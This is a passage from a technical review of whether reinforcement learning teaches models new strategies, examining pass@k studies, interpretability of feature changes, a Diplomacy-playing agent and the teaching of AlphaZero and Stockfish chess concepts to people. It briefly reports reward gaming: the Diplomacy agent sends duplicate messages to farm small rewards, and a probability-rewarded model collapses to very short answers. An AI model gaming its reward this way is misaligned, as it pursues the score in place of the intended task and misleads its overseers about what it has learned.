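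Some of the findings on composition extend to larger models. *Composition-RL (2026)* trained models on pairs of existing problems, joined so that the second needed the answer to the first, and tested them on chains of three. A model with 4 billion parameters reached 69% accuracy, compared with 40% after RL on the original problems. One with 30 billion reached 78%, compared with 58%. This agrees with Yuan's finding that practice on short combinations helps with longer ones. But these models had already trained on a vast amount of text, so RL could have strengthened a skill they already had, as in *Select and Improve*, rather than taught them a new one.

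A closer test for game-playing agents would be to remove one strategy from the human recordings and see whether RL brings it back. For StarCraft, researchers could delete every game in which a player built aircraft, train one agent by imitation on the remaining games and another on all of them, and then put both through the same RL. If only the second agent learned to use aircraft, the idea would have come from the human players, but if both did, RL would have found it without human examples of it. Qu's results suggest measuring, before any RL, how often the first agent builds an aircraft and goes on to win with it.

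## Language models compared before and after reinforcement learning

In the controlled experiments, researchers knew what imitation had taught a model because they had written the data themselves. Nobody knows this for a full-sized language model. But many developers publish the base model alongside the version after reinforcement learning, so outsiders can run the same tests on both. These models also write out their reasoning in ordinary words, and some researchers have looked for signs of hierarchy there. (Whether the written reasoning reflects the model's real computation is a separate question.)

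### Planning phrases

*Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Xu et al., 2025) claims that RL improves mathematical reasoning in two overlapping phases. The model first becomes reliable at routine steps such as arithmetic and substitution. Most of the improvement then comes from a wider range of high-level strategies, such as trying another approach or going back to check an assumption.

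To test this, the researchers had to separate planning from execution in the text. They extracted every run of three to five words from a large set of successful solutions. A language model turned each phrase into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and a clustering algorithm grouped phrases with similar meanings. The researchers counted how many solutions contained at least one phrase from each cluster, then kept the 20% of clusters with the highest counts. This was meant to favor phrases like "let's try a different approach", which can appear in a solution to almost any problem, over phrases like "add 5 to both sides", which fit only a few. Tokens inside the selected phrases count as *planning tokens*, and all others, including formatting, count as *execution tokens*.

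They followed eight models through RL and measured uncertainty in two ways. *Token entropy* is the model's uncertainty about its next token. *Semantic entropy* is the variety of the planning phrases it uses. If $p_i$ is the share of phrase $i$ among all the planning phrases, the semantic entropy in bits is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i.$$

A model that uses four phrases equally often scores 2 bits, while a model that uses one of them 97% of the time and the other three 1% each scores 0.24 bits.

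Early in training, the models quickly became more confident about execution tokens, then their confidence levelled off. In the Qwen models, semantic entropy kept rising, along with accuracy and solution length. The variety of steps that followed a given planning phrase stayed about the same. Wang and colleagues' explanation is that a model that can already do arithmetic gains little from new ways of doing it, but can still benefit from new ways of combining what it knows. They also had GPT-4o classify the errors in failed solutions. In every model, planning and strategy errors fell more than other errors.

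Some models didn't go through both phases. Stronger ones, such as Qwen3-4B-Instruct, had little or no first phase. The Llama-3.1-8B base model became reliable at routine steps but never widened its range of strategies, and its accuracy stagnated and then fell. In Qwen2.5-7B, errors other than planning errors didn't fall, which seems to conflict with the idea that RL starts by fixing routine steps. Wang and colleagues suggest that the routine steps may have improved without producing more correct answers, because a bad plan fails even when the model executes it well.

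### What the phrases measure

Wang and colleagues describe their phrases as a "functional proxy" for planning. Their published list includes "a simpler approach is" and "let's consider another case", which suggest planning, along with "but", "so", "now" and "rewrite the equation", which do so less clearly. Rewriting an equation is a routine step, and "so" can introduce almost anything. The selection method makes such entries likely. The researchers say that a planning phrase should be common across solutions and rare within each one, but the steps they describe check only the first criterion, which ordinary connecting words also meet.

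Removing a random 30% of the phrases from the analysis hardly changed the semantic entropy curves, so the finding doesn't depend on a few particular phrases. But random removal keeps roughly the same mixture of planning phrases and connecting words, so it doesn't test whether planning phrases are responsible for the finding.

Semantic entropy can also rise without any new strategy. A model that alternates between "wait", "hold on" and "on second thought" uses more varied phrases than one that always writes "wait", though it may be doing the same thing each time.

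For the phrases to be the upper level of a hierarchy, they would have to guide the steps that come after them. Wang and colleagues measured how varied the steps are after a given phrase. To find out whether the phrase makes a difference, one would compare this with how varied the steps are overall:

$$I = H(\text{steps}) - H(\text{steps} \mid \text{phrase}).$$

If $I$ is zero, knowing the phrase doesn't help predict the steps. A model might write "let's try a different approach" and then repeat the approach that just failed. Even a high value of $I$ wouldn't show whether the phrase affects the steps or only reflects a choice the model has already made. Researchers could test this by replacing the phrase with another and letting the model continue.

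Wang and colleagues trace the hierarchy to the human-written solutions in the pretraining data, and say that RL rediscovers it because it works. On their account, imitation supplied the high-level strategies and RL increased their use. This also explains why the strategies are easy to put into words, since people had already written them down.

### Training that favours planning

In ordinary GRPO, every token in an attempt gets the same advantage. Wang and colleagues designed a variant, HICRA, that changes the advantage of planning tokens from $A$ to

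$$A + 0.2\,|A|.$$

Suppose one attempt in eight succeeds. In the paper's version of GRPO, which subtracts the average reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, the successful attempt gets an advantage of 0.875 and each failed attempt gets −0.125. HICRA raises the advantage of planning tokens to 1.05 in the successful attempt and −0.10 in the failed ones. Training therefore reinforces planning tokens more when an attempt succeeds and penalizes them less when it fails.

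HICRA scored higher than the other method in 27 of 30 comparisons across five language models and six mathematics benchmarks. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on two of the benchmarks. AIME is a difficult US mathematics competition.

| Model | AIME 2024, GRPO | AIME 2024, HICRA | MATH-500, GRPO | MATH-500, HICRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 24.9 | 31.0 | 83.0 | 89.0 |
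| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 68.5 | 73.1 | 96.2 | 97.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 16.3 | 18.8 | 77.6 | 80.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8.9 | 8.3 | 53.0 | 54.8 |

Other methods can match these gains without singling out planning. On Qwen2.5-7B, an existing RL recipe called Open-Reasoner-Zero got the same score as HICRA on four of the six benchmarks, a higher score on one and a lower score on the other. HICRA also reduces the penalty for a large set of common phrases, which could help by keeping the model's writing varied. A good control would give the same boost to equally common phrases unrelated to planning.

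*Auxiliary Clues Aware's Geometry Problem Solving* (2026) independently tested HICRA, which boosts planning tokens, on geometry problems. HICRA scored 24.3, no better than the 24.8 from boosting tokens related to the diagram. Both scores were slightly higher than with supervised fine-tuning. A method built for geometry, which favours tokens that become more or less likely when the model sees a helpful clue, scored 31.7.

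### How pass@k works

Wang and colleagues assume that the base model already contains the strategies that RL brings out. Other researchers have tested a broader version of this idea by asking whether RL lets a model solve problems that the base model couldn't. Their usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem is correct. Researchers sample $n$ answers, count the $c$ correct ones and calculate

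$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

The fraction is the chance that $k$ answers drawn from the $n$ are all wrong. Suppose 2 of the 100 answers are correct. Then pass@1 is 2%. A draw of 50 answers misses both correct ones with probability $\frac{50}{100}\times\frac{49}{99}$, or about 25%, so pass@50 is about 75%.

This is an estimate from a single batch of 100. A model whose true success rate is 2% has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts, and the formula's estimates average 64% over many batches. A benchmark score is the average of these estimates over all the benchmark's problems.

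Which of two models scores higher can depend on $k$, the number of attempts allowed per problem. For example, a base model might solve every problem 2% of the time, while an RL model always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the rest. The RL model leads by 60% to 2% with one attempt, but the base model leads by 64% to 60% with 50.

### The case that RL only sharpens

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared Qwen and Llama models with versions trained by RL on answers that a program could check. In mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, the RL models solved more problems when given one attempt or a few at each, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its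 RL version when each had 128 attempts per problem. During one training run, the share of problems solved in a single attempt (pass@1) rose, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell.

The base models would also plausibly have produced the RL models' solutions. Yue and colleagues conclude that RL made solutions the base models could already produce more likely, but lost some of the rarer ones. Training a model to imitate a stronger model's solutions, by contrast, could add reasoning patterns that the weaker model had lacked.

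Guessing can inflate pass@k. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. To check, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that a model solved in less than 5% of attempts. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the base model solved 25 such problems and reasoned correctly at least once on 24 of them. On AIME 2024 it solved 7, one of which they couldn't classify, and it reasoned correctly at least once on 5 of the other 6. The RL model's results were similar, at 23 of 25 on GSM8K and 4 of 6 on AIME 2024. Guessing is also unlikely to explain the results in programming, where an answer must pass a set of tests.

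### Longer training

Yue and colleagues limit their conclusion to current methods and suggest that larger-scale RL might do more. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026) cites *ProRL* (Liu and colleagues, 2025) for the view that prolonged RL can extend the range of problems a model can solve.

*Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes long RL training of a model with 1.5 billion parameters that had first learned from a stronger model's answers. The model's scores rose by 14.7% in mathematics, 13.9% in programming and 54.8% on logic puzzles. These ordinary benchmark gains don't show whether the starting model could have solved the same problems with more attempts.

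The training used a KL penalty but periodically replaced the reference policy with the current model, which let the model move further from where it began. In the earlier example, a model that was right 10% of the time could reach 23% with β = 1. If training restarted from that new policy and reached its optimum again, the model would be right 45% of the time, and after a third round, 69%. Repeated resets weaken the argument that a KL penalty keeps RL close to the imitated model. The resets still only multiply the probabilities of answers that the model can already sample, unless what it learns from one problem carries over to others.

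Du and colleagues also found that a training run can seem to have reached its limit when it hasn't. One of theirs levelled off because its learning rate was shrinking on schedule. When they restarted it and trained for 2,000 more steps at a constant rate, the share of correct answers rose from 30.0% to 40.8%.

### Tasks with tools

Many of today's models act over many turns, searching websites or calling other programs and reading the results. Such tasks seem a better place to look for new abilities. If a task needs 30 correct choices in a row and the base model gets each one right half the time, it will succeed about once in a billion attempts, even though it can do each step.

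Zhai and Shao (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, found that RL on tool use extended what the agent could do. The RL agent's lead over the base model grew with the number of attempts, whereas Yue and colleagues had found the opposite. Supervised fine-tuning on matched data made the agent solve fewer of the same tasks. Zhai and Shao conclude that RL can teach new abilities when a task requires the agent to combine steps that the base model can't put together alone.

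*Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. It tested 14 pairs of published models, each a base model and its post-trained version, with up to 128 attempts at every task in three agent benchmarks. As the number of attempts grew, the base models usually overtook the post-trained ones. The clearest case was Gemma-4-31B on WebShop, where the agent must find and buy a product that fits a description.

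| Result in 128 attempts | Base model | Finished model |
|---|---|---|
| Always succeeds | 0% of tasks | 26.0% |
| Sometimes succeeds | 87.6% | 30.0% |
| Never succeeds | 12.4% | 44.0% |

The finished model is far more dependable than the base version, but it never completes more than three times as many tasks. The base version overtook it after about three attempts. For the 4-billion-parameter model in the same family, the base version still hadn't overtaken the finished one after 128 attempts.

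Oh and colleagues summarise the loss in a number they call the *sharpening tax*. They first measure how much a model gains from extra attempts:

$$S(K)=\frac{p_K-\bar p}{1-p_1}.$$

Here $p_k$ means pass@k, and $\bar p$ is the average of $p_1, p_2, \dots, p_{K-1}$. The tax is the base model's $S(K)$ minus the finished model's. At $K = 128$, it was positive in 36 of the 42 combinations of model and benchmark. The tax can be positive even when the finished model solves more problems than the base model. This would happen if the finished model solved 70% of them at every $k$ while the base model rose from 2% to 60%.

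Several differences between the two studies could explain their disagreement. The developers of the finished models don't fully disclose their training, which may include supervised fine-tuning as well as RL. If fine-tuning narrows an agent's range, as Zhai and Shao found, it may account for part of the tax. However, Oh and colleagues also found a tax when they ran RL on single tasks. Changing how much randomness the model used for each task reduced the tax.

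The test conditions also differed between the models in each pair. Oh and colleagues gave the base models a simple prompt and more forgiving rules for calling tools, which raised their average pass@32 on one benchmark from 15% to 49%. The finished models did worse with these changes, so the researchers tested them without the changes. In the main comparison, they also switched off the finished models' "thinking" mode, in which the models reason at length before acting. This may have hidden much of what RL taught them.

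### Rewards and confidence

Some researchers use "distribution sharpening" in a narrower sense, for making a model's most likely answers even more likely, whether or not they are correct. Suppose a model gives three answers with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. Squaring these and rescaling them gives about 78%, 20% and 2%. If the second answer is correct, the model is now less likely to give it. Training with a reward for correct answers can instead make the second answer more likely than the first.

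*Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie, 2026) compared two rewards in the same RL set-up. One was for answering a mathematics problem correctly, and the other was the probability that the base model gave to the response. When rewarded for correct answers, Qwen2.5-3B finished with a score of 66.9% on MATH-500. When rewarded for probability, it peaked at 63.5%, then fell to 19.6% by the end of training. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so shorter texts tend to have higher probabilities, and the model drifted towards very short answers. Removing the incentive to end early raised the final score under the probability reward to 60.0%.

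With a stronger model on harder competition problems, rewarding correct answers was consistently better, and methods that only steer the model toward likely answers as it responds did worse than ordinary sampling.

These results are evidence against the idea that RL merely makes a model more confident. They don't refute Yue and colleagues, who accept that the reward selects correct answers and ask whether the base model could already produce them. Mittal and colleagues' results don't address that question because they measured success on a single attempt.

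Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, propose a more practical way to distinguish eliciting an ability from creating one. A language model gives nearly every text some probability, so "could produce" has to mean something like "could produce within a realistic number of attempts". They call the set of such behaviours the model's *accessible support*. Training *elicits* an ability if it makes behaviour within that set more reliable, and *creates* one if it enlarges the set. By this standard, the same training run might elicit an ability in a large model and create it in a small one. They also point out that a higher benchmark score could result from either.

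### Why neither score reveals an abstraction

Neither a rise in pass@k at large $k$ nor a rise only in pass@1 shows whether the model has learned a new abstraction.

Suppose a model can use two methods, each of which solves a different half of the problems, and it chooses between them at random. Its pass@1 is 50% and its pass@10 is 99.9%. If RL trains it to pick the right method for each problem, pass@1 rises to 100% and pass@10 hardly changes. The small arithmetic models that learned when to reason forwards and when to reason backwards improved similarly. Such a model has learned a high-level rule that a person could state in a sentence, but someone who compared the model before and after RL only at large $k$ would conclude that it had learned nothing new.

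The scores can also mislead in the other direction. A model's pass@1 may rise because it has memorised answers or learned to format them as required, and its pass@k may rise because its guesses have become more varied. A model that settles on one good general method may lose pass@k because it no longer tries the unusual approaches that occasionally worked. To find out what has changed, researchers have to look at how the models reach their answers, and some have compared the models' internal activity.

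### Features shared by three models

A sparse autoencoder describes the activity of one network, while a *sparse crosscoder* describes several networks with a single list of features. Each feature has a separate set of weights for rebuilding each network's activity. If the weights for one network are much larger than those for the others, the feature belongs mainly to that network.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, used crosscoders to compare a base model with two models trained from it on the same 47,000 mathematics problems. One learned by GRPO from the final answers, with no KL penalty. The other learned by supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions. They did this for Qwen3-4B and Qwen2.5-7B. A feature's share for the RL model is

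$$\frac{\lVert w_{\text{RL}}\rVert}{\lVert w_{\text{base}}\rVert+\lVert w_{\text{SFT}}\rVert+\lVert w_{\text{RL}}\rVert},$$

where $w$ stands for the feature's weights and SFT for supervised fine-tuning. A feature that all three models use equally has a share of one third for each.

The models shared most features. Fine-tuning produced many features that were almost exclusive to the fine-tuned model, while RL produced few such features. This fits the idea that RL mostly reuses what the base model has learned. But fine-tuning used a learning rate 50 times that of RL, so the difference may partly reflect the size of the updates rather than the kind of training.

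The RL models also improved on some tests unrelated to mathematics. To look for the features responsible, Shi and colleagues selected questions that the base model got wrong and the RL model got right. They kept the features that were more active in the RL model on these questions in all five general tests. This left 50 features for Qwen3-4B and 16 for Qwen2.5-7B.

They then set these features to zero in the RL model and separately raised them to a fixed high value in the base model. The table shows the percentage of the selected questions on which the RL model lost its correct answer or the base model gained one. The researchers hadn't used the last two tests to choose the features.

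| Test | 4B: RL model loses | 4B: base model gains | 7B: RL model loses | 7B: base model gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 46.2 | 36.3 | 21.9 | 12.5 |
| CommonsenseQA | 43.9 | 36.0 | 24.4 | 24.4 |
| HeadQA | 21.2 | 21.2 | 23.8 | 14.3 |
| SciQ | 14.0 | 38.0 | 44.4 | 55.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | 33.3 | 33.3 | 20.0 | 40.0 |
| LogiQA | 24.5 | 23.3 | 24.0 | 24.0 |
| PIQA | 17.6 | 28.2 | 11.8 | 32.9 |

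The features clearly affect the answers, but the choice of questions makes the effects hard to interpret. Shi and colleagues used only questions that the RL model got right and the base model got wrong, so any disturbance could only lower the RL model's score or raise the base model's. PIQA has two options per question, so the base model becomes correct whenever it changes its answer. On a question with four options, a random switch away from a wrong answer is right a third of the time. They report no comparison with randomly chosen features, which would have shown how much of the effect comes from disturbance alone.

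It is also unclear what the features represent. Shi and colleagues avoided choosing features by the words they respond to, such as "wait" or "however", because they thought general features shouldn't depend on particular words. They don't describe the chosen features in words either. The features might represent something high-level, such as a habit of comparing all the options, or something simple. Before RL, Qwen3-4B scored 20.1% on CommonsenseQA, no better than guessing among the five options for each question. RL may have taught it little more than how to match its answer to an option.

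### Features followed through training

Researchers also want to know when features change during RL. Shi and colleagues trained a separate crosscoder for each stage of training and reported that the most distinctive features kept changing under RL. But, as they note, the same feature number needn't refer to the same feature in different crosscoders, so features are hard to compare between stages.

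Du and colleagues avoided this problem by training one sparse autoencoder on activity from every stage and then keeping it fixed. They studied Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct at 13 points in 600 steps of RL on mathematics. The autoencoder had 12,288 features and read the second-to-last of the model's 28 layers. They calculated each feature's *drift*, the change in its average activity between the start and the end of training.

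Only about ten features changed substantially. Those that became more active responded to arithmetic symbols, mathematical typesetting, paragraph breaks and the start of a new reasoning step. Those that became less active responded to the people, objects and units in the problem, and to connecting text. About 86% of the total increase came in the first 50 steps.

To test whether the strengthened features mattered, the researchers added them to the base model's activity. They scored the answers twice, once requiring the tags that RL had rewarded and once ignoring the format.

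| Model | Correct, with tags | Correct, any format | Used the tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| Base with features added | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
| After RL | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |

Adding the features raised the strict score about as much as RL did. But the lenient score hardly changed in either case, so most of the improvement came from formatting answers correctly. On one problem about DVDs, the base model got the correct answer, 7, but received no credit because it left out the tags. The RL model did almost the same arithmetic and included the tags.

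Du and colleagues also tested 29 GSM8K problems that a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, got wrong before RL and right afterwards. The pre-RL version solved each one at least once in 64 attempts. In another test, putting a few worked examples in a base model's prompt produced most of the improvement that RL did on GSM8K, but not on the harder MATH-500. The examples raised the GSM8K score from 39.6% to 74.8%, compared with 76.0% after RL without examples. They raised the MATH-500 score from 36.0% to 45.2%, compared with 61.4% after RL.

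A separate group of features affected the reasoning. When the researchers removed these features from the RL model, lenient accuracy on GSM8K fell from 35.8% to 24.2%, while removing a group of formatting features changed it by less than one percentage point. Without the reasoning features, the model still wrote orderly solutions but used wrong numbers. Its scores on tests of logic and general knowledge hardly fell. The model therefore seems to use these features for arithmetic rather than for choosing a strategy. Adding them to the base model raised accuracy by only 6 percentage points, whereas RL raised it by about 34. They stayed active throughout a solution in the RL model but faded in the base model.

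The features that changed most were not high-level in the sense of representing a strategy or a subgoal. The closest were those that mark the start of a new step. This overlaps with the results of Wang and colleagues, whose list of planning phrases includes a heading that begins a numbered step, though Du and colleagues interpreted their features as formatting. Such a heading might be both, since dividing a solution into steps organises it, but it can also be mere decoration.

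The method may have missed higher-level changes. The researchers measured drift on the last token of the problem, before the model had begun its solution, so they wouldn't have seen a strategy that forms during the solution. They looked mainly at a layer close to the output, where much of the activity concerns the next token. Their autoencoder also left about half of the variation in activity unexplained. They found similar formatting features in models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, but their tests of the effects of features in those models were inconclusive.

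### An agent that plays Diplomacy

Mathematics problems offer few opportunities for strategies that last for hours. Diplomacy is closer to StarCraft in this respect. Seven players each control a European power, negotiate by private message, and then simultaneously issue orders to their armies and fleets. They often need allies and sometimes betray them.

In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) used RL to train Qwen3-235B, a language model with 235 billion parameters, on this game. The model earned 1 point for each supply centre (a type of territory) it gained, and smaller rewards for being ahead of its starting position and for sending messages. They used no KL penalty. Only one of the two runs they studied improved steadily.

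The features in this study come from a second model, Gemma 3 27B, rather than from the agent's own network. The researchers gave Gemma transcripts of the agent's games and used an existing sparse autoencoder with about 262,000 features to describe Gemma's activity as it read them. The features therefore label the agent's text but don't describe the computation that produced it. Using 900 transcripts from the successful run, the researchers picked out features whose activity on the agent's words rose or fell during training. A language model described each feature and combined related ones into what the researchers call meta-features.

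Some of the changes look strategic. Later in training, the agent more often proposed dividing the map into separate spheres of influence. Other changes were stylistic or accidental. The agent increasingly played the part of Napoleon and used royal titles, although this earned no points. It also sent duplicate messages, which earned 0.02 points each, and the habit spread to its diary entries, where duplicates earned nothing.

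A proposal to divide the map could reflect a high-level choice that governs many later moves, or it could just be a way to persuade the other player. The same transcripts include the agents' orders, so researchers could check whether an agent that proposes a division then keeps to its own side, or at least plans its attacks around the division.

Yan and colleagues tested the descriptions by showing language models two short excerpts from games, one from early in training and one from late, and asking which came later. Of 29 meta-features, 26 significantly improved the models' answers. Thirty-two human volunteers saw 12 of the meta-features, of which seven improved their accuracy and five lowered it. The description of spheres of influence raised their accuracy from 48% to 100%, while a description of diplomacy in foreign languages lowered it to 20%. These figures are rough because the volunteers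 gave only 277 answers across 18 descriptions.

The volunteers also saw six descriptions that a language model had written by summarising whole games, but only one helped them. Yet three of the project's developers had judged such summaries the most helpful kind. Evidently, a description can seem informative to an expert but be of little use to someone trying to apply it. The test was easier than predicting the agent's next move, because the researchers had chosen excerpts in which the described behaviour was likely to appear.

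In a further test, Yan and colleagues put ten of the described behaviours into the instructions of an untrained copy of the model, which then played France. Its average score over ten games was 43.65, 14% higher than its average of 38.20 over ten games with the standard instructions. If the descriptions caused the improvement, some of what the agent learned through RL had been passed on in words alone. The reported significance level, p = 0.006, overstates the evidence. It fits the reported averages and standard deviations only if each group had twenty games, and with ten it would be between 0.05 and 0.07. Some of the behaviours, such as building coalitions, are also ordinary good advice, so a fairer comparison would give the other group general Diplomacy tips.

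## Whether people can learn an agent's strategy from a description

Descriptions of the Diplomacy agent's habits helped some volunteers and misled others, so a description that sounds right may still not help people learn. It is better to test a description by teaching people with it and measuring whether they can do something they couldn't do before.

The computer scientist Donald Michie proposed a standard of this kind in 1988, according to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026). In Michie's terms, a weak learning system improves its predictions by studying data, and a strong one also states what it has learned in explicit symbols. An ultra-strong one passes its knowledge on to people, who then perform better than they would have by studying the data themselves. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, express the benefit as a difference between two groups:

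$$E = \tau_{\text{explained}} - \tau_{\text{unaided}}.$$

Each τ is a group's average score on new problems. One group studied an explanation and the other studied only examples. Without the second group, researchers can't separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of practice.

### Extracting concepts from AlphaZero

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for chess ideas that AlphaZero had learned but people hadn't, then tried to teach them to four grandmasters. AlphaZero learned by self-play, so it couldn't have copied these ideas from human games. An earlier version appeared as a preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023).

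They represent a concept by a vector, which is a list of weights on the numbers in one layer of the network. To find one, they run AlphaZero's tree search on a position and compare the line of play it prefers with lines it rates as worse. They then look for the vector with the smallest weights that scores the preferred line at least as high at every step:

$$\min \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad\text{such that}\quad v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-} \ \text{ for every } t.$$

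Here $z_t^{+}$ and $z_t^{-}$ are the network's activity after $t$ moves of the preferred line and of the worse line, and $\lVert v \rVert_1$ is the sum of the sizes of the weights. Keeping this sum small sets most of the weights to zero. As written, a vector of zeros would satisfy the condition, so the method needs some minimum difference. They reversed the inequality for plans that work by avoiding something, such as losing a piece. They ignored pairs of lines that AlphaZero rated about equally, because its choice between them could be arbitrary.

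One of the layers Schut and colleagues used contains 16,384 numbers. With that many weights, it is easy to find a vector that separates the lines of play from a single position but may mean nothing in other positions. They therefore applied two filters to the candidate vectors.

The first filter tested whether another network could learn the concept. The researchers collected other positions in which the same vector favoured AlphaZero's preferred line. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished version in fewer than 20% of these positions. This requirement removed 97.6% of the candidates. The researchers trained the student to match the finished network's move probabilities on some of the positions and tested it on the rest.

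Students learned faster from positions selected for a concept than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. After 50 passes through a small set, they reached a level that had taken between 10,000 and 250,000 training steps of self-play. But they also improved more on random positions than students trained on random positions did, so the selected positions may have helped them improve at chess in general, as well as learn the concept.

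Schut and colleagues' second filter was for novelty. They recorded the network's activity on AlphaZero's games and on grandmasters' games, then checked which set of activity patterns could better reconstruct each concept's vector. They kept a concept only if the patterns from AlphaZero's games always did better, which removed a further 27.1%. Passing this filter shows that a concept is more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones, but a grandmaster might know the concept and seldom use it.

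### Teaching four grandmasters

All four players had won a world championship title. Each studied three or four concepts, different from the other players'. They first chose moves in four puzzles per concept, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines. Finally, they tried new puzzles for the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Player | Before | After | Change in percentage points |
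|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

(The paper lists the fourth player's gain as 6 points, which would be right for 7 of 16.)

The players' combined score rose from 25% to 47%. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and did worse on two, for an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, but eight gains and two losses with a net gain of 11 puzzles imply a standard error of at least 0.3 across concepts. The improvement is probably real, but much less certain than the published figure suggests.

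The cause of the improvement is also uncertain, because the study had no comparison group. The new puzzles may have been easier, or the players may have learned to look for surprising moves. Schut and colleagues raise this last possibility, though they think players this strong already look for such moves. They could have tested it with the same grandmasters by giving each one some new puzzles on a concept that another player had studied but they had not.

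The players learned the concepts only from examples. Nobody told them which concept a puzzle illustrated, and the method doesn't produce a written description. Schut and colleagues argue that any description would make a new idea resemble old ones, because words already have meanings.

One of their concepts shows how hard it would be to write such a description. In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a sensible central square. AlphaZero moved it further, to a square where a pawn could chase it back to the grandmaster's square. This seems to waste a move, but the pawn's advance weakens Black's king, and White can later sacrifice the queen and come out better. Without the advance, the sacrifice loses. In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero made a quiet queen move that prepared the sacrifice of a pawn near its own king.

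Schut and colleagues suggest that both plans exploit the opponent's weaknesses while improving White's pieces. They admit it isn't clear exactly what the positions have in common. Even so, the player who studied this concept went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four.

People can learn from an agent's games without being taught concepts extracted from the agent. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Shin and colleagues, who found that human Go players improved after AlphaGo appeared, by breaking away from traditional strategies. The 2016 version of AlphaGo was trained first on human games and then by reinforcement learning, so this is the closest case to the agents in this report. But players have since studied with many programs, including ones trained by self-play, and it is hard to tell what they learned from each.

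### Turning a search tree into sentences

In *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language*, Cui, Ling and Ng (2026) taught strategies with words instead of examples. The strategies came from the search of the chess engine Stockfish, not from a network's internal activity. The paper defines a strategy as a choice of move for every position that might arise. A player typically has about 35 legal moves to choose from, so there are far too many positions to describe.

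They therefore cut the tree down. For each puzzle, they record the engine's best move, the opponent's three best replies and the engine's answer to each. This gives a tree of seven moves, or 25 if the puzzle lasts for another reply and answer. A program writes the tree as structured text, and a language model turns that into a short description for a player to follow.

In one puzzle, White's queen captures a protected knight. If Black's queen recaptures, White's knight gives check while attacking that queen, and White ends up a piece ahead. The solution in a chess manual explains this in one sentence. The version by OpenAI's o3 model also covers two replies in which Black doesn't take the queen, but it mistakenly calls the captured knight a pawn.

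To test a description, Cui and colleagues gave it to a listener who had to play out the puzzle. A listener could do well against the expected reply and have no idea what to do against another. So at each of the opponent's turns, they tried three replies, recorded the listener's answer to each, and continued with the reply that the listener had handled worst. Stockfish then judged the final position:

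$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-0.00368\,c}},$$

where $c$ is the listener's advantage in hundredths of a pawn. An equal position scores 0.5, and an advantage of five pawns scores 0.86.

The table shows average scores on 100 puzzles for two language models as listeners. In each case, o3 wrote the descriptions.

| What the listener received | o3 | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| The position only | 0.622 | 0.195 |
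| Names of the relevant concepts | 0.611 | 0.320 |
| A description based on the concept names | 0.648 | 0.475 |
| A description based on the tree | 0.813 | 0.580 |
| The tree itself | 0.851 | 0.602 |
| (Stockfish playing the puzzle) | 0.877 | 0.877 |

The description closed three quarters of the gap between o3's own play and Stockfish's. o3 did slightly better when it read the tree directly, so the description had lost some information. When o3 criticised and rewrote its descriptions, its score as a listener rose to 0.851. When the weaker gpt-oss-120b revised its descriptions in the same way, they contained long and often wrong analysis, and o3's score with them fell from 0.795 to 0.678.

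Cui and colleagues also tested 30 university students on 30 puzzles from a chess manual for children. Each student solved ten puzzles without help, ten with the manual's solutions and ten with o3's descriptions. The researchers rotated the puzzles so that each set appeared equally often in each condition.

| What the students received | Several replies tested | Expected reply only |
|---|---|---|
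| The position only | 0.437 | 0.452 |
| A human-written description | 0.531 | 0.573 |
| A model-written description | 0.513 | 0.604 |
| (Best possible score) | 0.722 | 0.722 |

The students benefited from both kinds of description. When the opponent played the expected reply, they closed roughly half of the gap to the best possible score, but only about 30% when the opponent could vary its replies. In that harder test they did slightly better with the human-written descriptions, whereas o3 did better with the model-written ones on the same puzzles. The students' two averages differ by only 0.018, so the order could easily change in another experiment. Still, the result suggests caution about using one language model to judge whether another's descriptions would help people.

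### Naming a concept and conveying a strategy

A player given a concept name such as "fork" learns that some move attacks two pieces at once, but not which move it is or what to do if the opponent avoids the threat. The names made no real difference to o3 but helped gpt-oss-120b, which started from a much lower score and may not have been searching for the right kind of move.

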